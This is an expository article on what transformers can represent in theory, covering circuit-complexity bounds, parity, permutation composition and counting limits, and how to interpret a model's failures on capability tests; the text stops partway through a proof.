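# What transformers can represent, and what a failed capability test shows

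## How transformers compute, and five reasons a model may fail a test

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly every large language model is a transformer, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Computer scientists prove theorems about what a transformer of a given size can compute, regardless of its training. Evaluators give trained models tasks and record how often they succeed. When a capable model fails an easy task, people often confuse these two kinds of evidence and conclude that it failed because transformers cannot do the task.

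Counting shows why that conclusion is premature. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were, starting from one letter and adding one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave the exact number at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated errors, but miscounted slightly longer rows almost every time. Among the models whose limit Dai and Fan could determine, the median lost count at 50 letters and the best at 627.

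This may not mean that Claude Fable 5 is unable to count past 317, because the limit can depend on details that should not matter. One frontier model counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Interpreting such an error requires knowing how the network computes an answer and where that process can go wrong.

### From text to a prediction

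Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be single characters, fragments of words or whole words. The network receives only each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. "Strawberry" may arrive as two or three numbers that do not show its letters, which is one reason models became known for miscounting its r's. Leading models now get that question right when a user asks it directly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they still failed on slight variants in November 2025, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

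In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight models how many characters a string contains. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% on English words that form a single token and 46.2% on words that split into six or more. Words that split into many tokens are also long, so the drop may be due to length. Random strings provide a more informative comparison because in most of the paper's tasks they are as long as the English words but split into smaller tokens (about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2). The two kinds of input differed significantly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Dai and Fan's test largely avoids the tokenization problem because each letter is its own token.

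After tokenization, a transformer does arithmetic on vectors. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard description. The network keeps one vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token. The vector at position *i* starts as the sum of an embedding, which depends only on the token there, and a positional encoding, which depends only on *i*. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors, each layer in two steps.

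The first step, attention, moves information between positions. Three matrices of learned weights turn each vector into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{i,l})}$$

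Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the queries and keys. The result at position *i* is the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}v_j$, transformed by another matrix. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This whole calculation is called an attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results.

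In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by another matrix, adding constants after each multiplication. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information about the original token is preserved.

One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software outside the network then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the input and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

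### The string "a a b a" in a single layer

If the task is to report how often the last token of an input occurs, the answer for "a a b a" is 3. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for one layer to solve this task, and a simplified version of each fits in a few lines.

Let the vector for "a" be (1, 0) and the vector for "b" be (0, 1), and leave out positions. Set the query and key matrices to zero. Every score is then 0, so softmax gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. If the values are just the vectors themselves, attention returns their average, (0.75, 0.25), which is the share of each token in the input. The layer adds this to the last position's own vector, (1, 0), and gets (1.75, 0.25). Now the feed-forward network subtracts 1 from both numbers and sets negatives to zero. That leaves (0.75, 0), because only the entry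 for the last token can exceed 1. Multiplying by the input length, 4, gives 3. (For inputs of one known length, that multiplication is simply a weight. A network that must handle many lengths has to get the length from the positional encodings.)

The method needs a separate coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The alternative uses attention to pick out matches. Suppose the last token's query scores 5 against the key of any "a" and 0 against "b". Softmax then gives each "a" a weight of about 0.333, roughly the reciprocal of the count, and "b" about 0.002. If the positional encoding marks the last position, that position's value can have a 1 in a spare coordinate where all the others have 0, and the head outputs roughly 1/3 there. The feed-forward network then has to turn 1/3 back into 3. This is easy for small counts, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001, so longer inputs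 need more precise arithmetic and a larger feed-forward network.

### The resources that theorems restrict

As the example shows, theorems about transformers have to account for the number of coordinates, the number of tokens, and the precision of the arithmetic. For a sense of scale, the table lists the usual symbols with their values for one real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Most values come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The precision comes from *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering study of the same model.

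| Symbol | Meaning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *L* (depth) | layers applied one after another in a forward pass | 43 |
| *d* (width) | length of the vector for each token | 4,096 |
| *H* | attention heads in a layer | 64 |
| *p* (precision) | bits that store each number | 4 or 8 for most weights |
| *n* (context length) | tokens in the input | up to 1 million in training |
| *m* (vocabulary size) | distinct tokens that can occur | about 128,000 |

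The match with theory is only approximate in places. DeepSeek's attention compresses stretches of the input before comparing them, which textbook attention does not do. In a theorem, *p* usually applies to every number in the calculation, including intermediate sums, but the table gives it only for the stored weights. Some papers, including Kolaitis and Sengupta's, use "width" for the product *H·d·p*.

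Intermediate tokens, also known as chain of thought, are another resource, but they have no row because they depend on how people run the model. They are text that a model generates before its answer and then takes as input. A single forward pass has *L* successive steps, however long the input is. Each intermediate token adds another pass, which can build on the tokens from earlier passes. A theorem about one forward pass therefore does not carry over to a model that can generate intermediate tokens before answering.

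### Five explanations of a failure

A model may fail a task because of a representational limit, meaning that no setting of the weights in its architecture computes the task. For example, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can report how often the most frequent token occurs, on all inputs, only if *d·H·p* is at least of the order of *m* or *n*, whichever is smaller. Below that bound, more training cannot make the model correct on all inputs.

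A model may also fail a test because training didn't find weights that do the task, even though they exist. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small transformer, with two layers and four heads, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on problems and answers left its accuracy below 1%, as it did for a 12-layer network. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the training examples first spelled out the intermediate steps and then gradually removed them until only the problem and answer remained. Someone who had seen only the ordinary runs could easily have concluded that the architecture couldn't do the task.

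In other cases the model has learned the ability, but the test does not elicit it. Elicitation includes anything used to draw out an ability: the prompt, its format, the token budget, tools, sampling, or further fine-tuning. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. With spaces between the words, it answered 14 every time. With commas, it answered 10, and it answered 9 when one apple was replaced with a banana, so it was not just repeating the same number. The results with commas are enough to show that the model had learned the task, but Venkatesh could also read the correct count from the model's internal vectors while it was giving the wrong answer.

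A model may also fail a test because it is unreliable, so that even good elicitation gets the right answer often but not always. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. When models had to succeed across repeats and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. For models like these, a single answer is weak evidence of inability if it is wrong, or of reliability if it is right.

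Finally, the test itself may be at fault. Dai and Fan ran their counting task through a reseller that advertised access to many well-known models. The eight Claude names they scanned all lost count at nearly the same point, between 460 and 480 letters, and gave almost identical wrong answers, although the real models' limits range from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that a single model served all the Claude names. An evaluator who trusted the labels would have attributed the results to the wrong models. Scoring rules can also mislead. Larni and colleagues mark a reply wrong if their software cannot parse it, which is sensible for some purposes but mixes formatting errors with counting errors.

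The border between weak elicitation and a faulty test is not sharp. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into components, including the exact model version, settings, tools, token budget, prompt and metric. A wrong version or a broken metric makes the test faulty, while a poor prompt is weak elicitation. A token budget that cuts the model off mid-answer could count as either, and in practice the important thing is that someone reports it.

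A representational limit bears on only one of these explanations, that the task is not representable. A proof in the other direction, that suitable weights exist, removes that explanation and leaves the remaining four open. (Whether a model that needs the right commas "can" count depends partly on what one means by an ability, which philosophers dispute.)

### Growing inputs and finite models

Even when a representational limit looks relevant, it may be a different kind of claim from the one a test suggests, because many of these theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. Yehudai and colleagues write their condition for the most frequent token as $dHp \ge \Omega(\min\{m,n\})$, where Ω means "at least some positive constant times". If vocabulary and context keep growing while *d*, *H* and *p* stay fixed, a one-layer transformer must eventually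 fail. The theorem does not give the constant, or the length at which a particular network fails.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 8 bits per number, *d·H·p* is 4,096 × 64 × 8, or about 2.1 million, while *m* is about 128,000. Unless the hidden constant is larger than about 16, a single textbook layer of that size already meets the condition. The theorem also does not cover the real model, which has 43 layers. It therefore gives no reason to think the model cannot do the task, though this does not show that it can.

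Kolaitis and Sengupta deliberately leave *n* unbounded, just as automata theory allows strings of any length, although every real model has a fixed maximum. Results that place transformers in complexity classes (groups of problems that need similar computing resources) often also let *p* grow with the logarithm of *n*. These results describe a sequence of increasingly precise machines, and a finished model is at most one of them.

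Most limits are also worst-case statements. For example, Yehudai and colleagues prove that a transformer with bounded weights miscounts at least one sequence by at least a certain amount. It might count all the others correctly. A test score, by contrast, is an average over inputs that an evaluator chose. A network subject to a worst-case limit can therefore score 99%, and one that scores near zero is failing far more often than the theorem requires.

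Dai and Fan know of no result that predicts or forbids exact counting of the rows of letters, at any length, in the models they tested. Lack of storage probably doesn't explain the errors, since 317 takes only nine bits in binary. The section sign allows a firmer conclusion. One model counts to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. If its embeddings for the two symbols were swapped, it would count to 89 with section signs, provided the tokenizer treats both separators alike. Better weights therefore exist for the same *L*, *d*, *H* and *p*, so a representational limit can't explain why the original model fails at 20.

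## Proofs about depth: what a fixed number of layers can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of successive steps, so we would expect it to fail on long enough inputs if a task needs more steps as its input grows. Theorists make this idea precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which they have studied for decades. The comparison establishes limits, but few of them apply to a model with dozens of layers at the input lengths it actually receives.

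### Circuits and threshold gates

A circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes in bits and outputs a bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families that contain a circuit for every length *n* and look at how size and depth grow with *n*. Three classes of problems matter for transformers. In all three, the size of the circuits may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

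- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, for some fixed *k*.
- NC1 has no threshold gates and allows at most two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow in proportion to log *n*.

The parity problem is to tell whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. AC0 circuits provably cannot solve it, but adding threshold gates makes a simple construction possible. For five bits, five gates test whether there are at least one, two, three, four or five 1s. A final gate checks whether more odd-numbered tests than even-numbered ones have succeeded. On the string 10110, tests one, two and three succeed. Two of these are odd-numbered and one is even-numbered, so the number of 1s is odd.

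TC0 is therefore strictly larger than AC0. It lies inside NC1, and most theorists believe NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but no one has proved it.

### Simulating a transformer with a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its precision grows no faster than log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. If its width is also fixed, each vector holds at most *c* log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*, which is enough to store a position in the text but not the whole text.

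The proof relies on lookup tables. A string of *c* log₂ *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible values, so a table with *n*ᶜ rows can describe any function of the string. A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate to recognise each row and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size, however complicated the function is. For *n* = 1,024 and *c* = 2, the table has about a million rows.

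The circuit then follows the transformer step by step:

1. A table turns each token and its position into a starting vector.
2. For every pair of positions, a table computes the attention score and its exponential.
3. At each position, threshold gates add up the *n* exponentials, which gives the denominator of the softmax.
4. Tables divide each exponential by that sum and multiply the result by the corresponding vector.
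5. Threshold gates add up the *n* weighted vectors.
6. A table combines the heads with the existing vector and applies the feed-forward network.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat in every layer. Each table has depth 3. If adding *n* numbers takes depth $d_\oplus$, which is a constant, the whole circuit has depth

$$3+(9+2d_\oplus)L.$$

This formula does not include the input length, so a textbook transformer with 43 layers, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash has, becomes a circuit of depth $390+86\,d_\oplus$ for inputs of every length.

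Because the tables can hold any function, the proof covers every setting of the weights that training could produce, and even replacements for softmax or the feed-forward network. It does not cover numbers with *n* bits, because a table for them would need 2ⁿ rows. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) closed most of this gap without using tables. Threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and approximate exponentials by summing enough terms of a series. The TC0 bound therefore still holds if the precision grows as *n*² or *n*¹⁰.

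Less precision or simpler attention gives a smaller class. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions. The table combines Chiang's result with bounds that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Attention | Precision | Class that contains every solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with all weight on one position | unlimited (rational numbers) | AC0 |
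| Softmax, or hard with equal weight on tied positions | constant | AC0 |
| Softmax, or hard with equal weight on tied positions | proportional to log *n* | TC0 |
| Softmax, or hard with equal weight on tied positions | polynomial in *n* | TC0 |

If each head copies from a single position, the circuit has no long sums to compute and so needs no threshold gates. Constant precision has a similar effect, because a head that averages over *n* tokens needs weights of 1/*n*, which round to zero when *n* is large enough.

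Such details can determine whether a transformer can represent even a very simple task. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay showed in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) that encoders with constant precision can't recognise a row of 0s followed by equally many 1s. (In encoders, unlike in the decoders that generate text, each position can also draw on later ones.) Yet Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, described how a transformer with hard attention and unlimited precision can do so. One head finds the last position, which gives the midpoint, and another looks for a 1 in the first half or a 0 in the second.

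The TC0 bound rules out few everyday tasks. Addition is in TC0 and does not even need threshold gates, so the bound does not imply that constant-depth transformers cannot add multi-digit numbers. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make that claim in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* and cite the bound among their reasons. Multiplication is in TC0 too, so the bound cannot explain why the networks that Bai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way failed to multiply. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that constant-depth transformers can simulate every TC0 circuit if their width may grow polynomially with *n*, so no smaller class bounds all of them.

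### Parity: a limit that later constructions got round

Parity became a standard test case because flipping any single bit changes the answer. Hahn used this to prove the first limits on attention. For hard attention, where each head attends to a single position, he showed how to fix a small share of the input bits, say 10%, so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. On a long enough input, some of the remaining bits have no effect on the output, although flipping any of them changes the parity, so the network must make mistakes.

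Softmax gives every position some weight, and Hahn's result for it is weaker. Changing one symbol moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity but nearly the same final vector, so the probability the network gives to "odd" must approach 1/2 on long inputs. This limits the network's confidence, but the network can still be right every time if the probability always falls on the correct side of 1/2. Hahn also pointed out that his results are asymptotic, and that for any maximum length one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes.

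Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a single transformer with two layers that computes parity correctly at every length. If the string contains *k* ones, the network works as follows:

1. The first layer's attention averages the bits, which gives *k*/*n*.
2. The feed-forward network at each position *i* compares *i*/*n* with *k*/*n* and produces a nonzero value only where *i* = *k*.
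3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between them shows whether position *k* is odd or even.

They ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no errors. Its confidence shrinks with string length, as Hahn predicted. For a string of 999 bits and typical settings, their formula gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Software that always picks the most probable token would get every string right, while software that samples would be right only about half the time. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector, can bring the confidence arbitrarily close to certainty, but only without the small constant that real implementations add for numerical stability.

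This construction needs a position encoding that depends on the length of the input, which language models do not normally have. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) describes a three-layer transformer without that requirement, but it is an encoder. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes a four-layer version that also works in decoders, with ordinary softmax and no layer normalisation.

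They also proved that one layer cannot compute parity, however precise its numbers are. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. Parity has an average sensitivity of *n*. In one layer, each head outputs a ratio of two sums, and every bit contributes separately to those sums. A function of a fixed number of such ratios has an average sensitivity of at most about √*n*, up to logarithmic factors. (One layer can compute majority, which is whether more than half the bits are 1 and has an average sensitivity of about √*n*.) Two layers can compute parity, so a limit for hard attention does not hold for softmax. Training may still not find the solution, and Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn parity.

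### Composing permutations of five objects

Parity can be computed by counting the 1s, because their order does not matter. Counting is not enough for composing permutations, where order matters. Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, each input token gives one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and the task is to report the final arrangement. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives BCADE. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

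A sequential program would keep track of the arrangement and update it *n* times. A constant-depth circuit would need a quicker method, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that sequences of such permutations can simulate any NC1 circuit. A stretch of the sequence represents a condition by leaving the cups alone if the condition is false and moving all five in a cycle if it is true. For two conditions with stretches *a* and *b*, performing *a*, then *b*, then undoing *a*, then undoing *b* acts as an AND gate. The moves cancel if either condition is false, while suitably chosen cycles leave another cycle of all five cups if both are true.

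Another permutation turns true into false, and together these steps can express any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each level of gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit whose depth is proportional to log *n* becomes a sequence of polynomial length. The method fails with four or fewer cups, because nesting it a few times leaves every cup where it was.

If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose permutations of five objects at every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Most theorists think the two classes differ, which would mean that no fixed-depth transformer can do this task at every length. Chiang gives an example closer to ordinary reasoning. Transformers can check whether the brackets in a logical formula match, but deciding whether the formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1.

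This limit still allows a lot of computation at realistic lengths. Composition is associative, so one can combine neighbouring pairs of permutations simultaneously, then combine the results in the same way until one permutation remains. Combining a pair means looking up an entry in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 results. Each round halves the number of permutations, so 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

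Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can carry out this method. Their theorem covers every regular language, which is any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input. It gives a sufficient depth of

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil+5,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. That comes to 45 layers for 1,024 permutations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 43 layers would be enough for 512, and 85 layers would be enough for a million. A model with over a hundred layers could, as far as this theory goes, compose more permutations than fit in its context. (The paper's introduction gives lengths of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. Those figures leave out the rounding, and with it the formula guarantees 64 and about 262,000.)

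The construction uses hard attention and a slightly modified normalisation, so it does not carry over exactly to commercial models. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. But Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on the task, using the 60 permutations that consist of an even number of swaps. For each depth, they recorded the greatest length at which the best network reached at least 95% accuracy. This length doubled with roughly every 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the theorem. According to their fitted line, a network with 24 layers can handle about 310 permutations, whereas the formula guarantees only 16. The formula therefore gives a sufficient depth, but fewer layers may be enough.

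Width helped much less. Doubling it in a six-layer network added only about seven permutations. This fits the theory, in which a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially.

A similar method can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, a task that resembles following a chain of inferences. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 32 layers are enough for 128 points. However, their construction needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space for *n* points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, so context length may be a tighter limit than depth.

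### Looking up one fact with the result of another

The limits on permutation composition rest on a conjecture about circuits. Other proofs avoid such conjectures by measuring how much information attention can carry. Suppose a text lists everyone's mother and everyone's employer, and the question is who employs Ana's mother. If *f* gives a person's mother and *g* gives a person's employer, the task is to compute *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *x* is Ana. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single layer cannot always do this.

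The layer computes the query at the last position, where the answer appears, before it has identified Ana's mother. The list of employers can affect the result only through a weighted sum of values and a sum of weights, which together make *d* + 1 numbers per head, or *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits in total. These bits must determine every entry in the list for the answer to be right whoever the mother is. A list of *n* entries with *n* possible values each contains *n* log₂ *n* bits of information. If that is more than *H*(*d* + 1)*p*, the layer must get some questions wrong.

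With the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 8 bits per number, one textbook layer could carry about 2.1 million bits, so the argument would apply only to lists of more than about 124,000 entries. Peng and colleagues stress that their result concerns one layer, that the error probability need not be close to one, and that the functions must be large compared with the layer. A second layer removes the obstacle, because the last position can fetch the mother's name in the first layer and use it as a query in the second. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts the proof to single layers of state-space models, which process text in order with a fixed-size memory instead of attention.

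Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this approach to any constant number of layers. Like the limit for one layer, theirs needs no unproved conjecture. The task is a chain of *L* lookups in which each result, together with a new piece of the question, determines the next lookup:

$$i_1=f_1(w_1),\quad i_2=f_2(w_2,i_1),\quad \ldots,\quad i_L=f_L(w_L,i_{L-1}).$$

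The text lists the functions in reverse order, so the table for the last lookup comes first and the question comes at the end. In a decoder, the position that holds the table for the last lookup therefore receives no information about which entry will be needed.

To prove the limit, Chen and colleagues model the network as a conversation among several players, who each hold part of the text and exchange one round of messages per layer. In each round, a player sends its information to the players who hold earlier text, and each of them sends back a short reply. The sender keeps the replies, but the players who replied forget what they were sent, just as early positions in a decoder never store anything about later ones. Chen and colleagues then construct, round by round, a large set of function tables that all lead to the same replies. After *L* rounds, the player who holds the question cannot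 tell these tables apart, although they require different answers.

The theorem states that a decoder with *L* layers cannot solve the chain of *L* lookups if

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With one extra layer, *L* + 1 in total, a network whose size grows only as a power of log *n* can solve the task. So can a single-layer network that writes *L* intermediate tokens. An encoder needs only about log *L* layers, because its positions can combine tables in both directions.

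The theorem is, however, an extremely weak limit on real models. For two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and *H·d·p* is larger than that in any useful network. Even with one head, one number per token and 8 bits per number, the theorem would apply only to texts of more than 10²³¹ tokens. It proves that depth matters in principle, but it can't explain why a particular model fails at a chain of three or four lookups.

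### Which limits depend on conjectures

The containment in TC0 is a theorem. Concluding that a transformer cannot do a certain task also requires a proof that the task lies outside TC0, which is usually missing. The table separates the two kinds of limit. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

| Task that the network cannot do at every length | Network | Unproved premise |
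|---|---|---|
| Parity | fixed depth, hard attention on one position | none |
| Parity | one layer, softmax | none |
| Looking up *g*(*f*(*x*)) | one layer, *H*(*d* + 1)*p* below *n* log₂ *n* | none |
| Chain of *L* lookups | decoder with *L* layers and small *H·d·p* | none |
| Composing permutations of five objects; evaluating logical formulas | fixed depth | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solving systems of linear equations | fixed depth | TC0 ≠ P |
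| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | fixed depth | TC0 ≠ NP |

The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is the least safe of the three. NC1 lies inside P, and P lies inside NP, so a proof of it would also show that TC0 differs from P and from NP, but proving either of those would not prove it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described whether TC0 equals P as an open question, so nobody had yet shown that TC0 differs from NC1.

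For at least one natural problem, computing the permanent of a matrix, the limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside a version of TC0 in which a very fast program must be able to describe the circuit for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 simulation allowed a slower program, so they listed the permanent among the conditional limits. Chiang's simulation meets the stricter requirement. Together, Allender's and Chiang's theorems imply that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial precision can compute permanents of every size in a single forward pass.

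Researchers can rely on a conjecture for decades before it turns out to be false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of studies had relied on it, although Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had long publicly doubted it.

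OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts the solutions of formulas with clauses of any fixed length in less than exponential time, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithm also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that, for long enough clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying every possible assignment.

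The proofs of the limits in the table above used neither hypothesis, but the strong form supports several results about how long a transformer takes to run. In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it to show that computing *L* layers with *H* heads on *N* tokens takes roughly *LHN*² time, even when the vectors are short. They cite earlier results on single attention heads that made the same assumption.

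Their own theorem can also be based on the 3-OV Hypothesis, which states that, given *n* vectors of 0s and 1s, finding three with no coordinate where all three have a 1 takes roughly *n*³ time. The strong hypothesis implied this one, but the 3-OV Hypothesis could still be true if the strong one is false. Saha and colleagues' bound for long vectors, which are about as long as the text, depends on neither hypothesis. These results concern the time needed to compute a transformer's output. A faster algorithm would make the same model run faster without changing which tasks its weights can represent.

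If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, the simulation theorem would still hold, but it would no longer give any reason to think that a fixed number of layers cannot compose permutations.

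## Proofs about width and precision: when exact counting is possible

Counting needs very little depth, since constant-depth threshold circuits can do it, and so can a single transformer layer with long enough vectors and precise enough numbers. The limits on counting therefore concern width, precision and the number of heads, and the proofs of these limits don't rely on conjectures about circuits.

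Yehudai and colleagues study two tasks, counting how often the last token (the query) appears and counting how often the most frequent token appears. For "a a b b a c c d a", both answers are 4. The second task is harder because the network has to compare the counts of all the tokens instead of looking up one.

### One coordinate for each token

The histogram method gives each distinct token its own coordinate and averages the token vectors, as in the earlier "a a b a" example. Yehudai and colleagues prove that it counts the queried token without error whenever *d* is at least *m*.

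If *d* is smaller than *m*, the token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, and different texts can produce the same average. For example, four tokens in two dimensions could have the vectors (1, 0) for "a", (0, 1) for "b", (−1, 0) for "x" and (0, −1) for "y". The vectors in "a x a" add up to (1, 0), and so do those in "b y a". Both texts also have three tokens and end in "a", so no feed-forward network applied after the averaging can tell that "a" occurs twice in the first and once in the second.

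The problem is milder in larger dimensions. The histogram method takes the dot product of the total and the query's vector, so each copy of another token adds the dot product of the two tokens' vectors to the count. For vectors of length 1, Lloyd Welch's 1974 bound implies that if *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of tokens has a dot product with absolute value at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. When *d* is 16,384, this is about 1/181, so 91 copies of one token can shift the count of another by more than a half.

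The task is difficult because the query can be any token. A network that counts only "a" needs just one coordinate, whatever the vocabulary size.

Higher precision can also make up for missing coordinates. Suppose each token's vector has only one coordinate, which is 1 for "a", 10 for "b" and 100 for "c". A total of 213 then means three a's, one b and two c's, as long as no token occurs more than nine times. One coordinate is enough, but the number of digits it needs grows with the vocabulary.

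### Sharing attention among matching tokens

Using attention to pick out matches takes far fewer coordinates. If the query gives all *c* matching tokens a high score *T*, each gets a weight of about 1/*c*.

Let all token vectors have length 1, and let *J* be the largest product of two different ones. A token that does not match then scores at most *TJ*. Yehudai and colleagues show that the non-matching tokens disturb the count by less than a half if

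$$T>\frac{\ln(2n)}{1-J}.$$

Random vectors make *J* small as long as *d* is large compared with log *m*. By this argument, 128,000 tokens can have vectors with 16,384 coordinates and no product between two different vectors above 0.054. A score of 14 is then enough for a text of 131,072 tokens.

The feed-forward network still has to turn 1/*c* into *c*. A network with one hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit adds at most one bend. A straight line passes through at most two of the points (1/*c*, *c*), so the function needs at least *n*/2 pieces to be exact for every count up to *n*. Yehudai and colleagues' construction uses four hidden units for each count.

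They also state that the number of hidden units must grow in proportion to *n* even if the output only has to be within a half of the right integer. Their proof contains a mistake. It requires a bend between 1/*k* and 1/(*k* − 3) for every *k*, but the straight line through (1/97, 97) and (1/100, 100) gives 98.02 at 1/98 and 99.02 at 1/99, which round to the right integers without a bend.

In general, the line through the points for *a* and *b* overshoots the counts between them by at most $(\sqrt b-\sqrt a)^2$. If $\sqrt b-\sqrt a$ is less than 1, lowering the line by half a unit keeps every error below a half, so one piece can cover almost the whole range from one square number to the next. Roughly √*n* pieces are enough, or about 362 for 131,072 tokens, so the size of the network still grows with *n*, but much more slowly.

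The curve's steepness is a bigger obstacle. Its slope at 1/*n* has magnitude *n*², about 17 billion for that text length, so even a tiny error in 1/*c* can change the answer.

### How much information one layer can carry

The one-layer bound for the most frequent token, $dHp\ge\Omega(\min\{m,n\})$, follows from the set disjointness problem. Alice and Bob have each answered the same *k* yes-or-no questions and want to know whether they both said yes to at least one. Andrew Yao proved in 1979 that any deterministic procedure requires them to exchange at least *k* bits in the worst case.

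If a one-layer transformer could find the highest count, Alice and Bob could use it to solve their problem:

1. For each question *i*, Alice writes the token $s_i$ if she said yes and $y_i$ if she said no. Bob continues the text with $s_i$ for yes and $z_i$ for no. They end it with a query token that both know. If they share a yes, some token occurs twice. Otherwise every token occurs once.
2. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentials of her tokens' scores and sends Bob the sum, which takes *p* bits. Bob adds his own and sends back the total, which takes another *p* bits.
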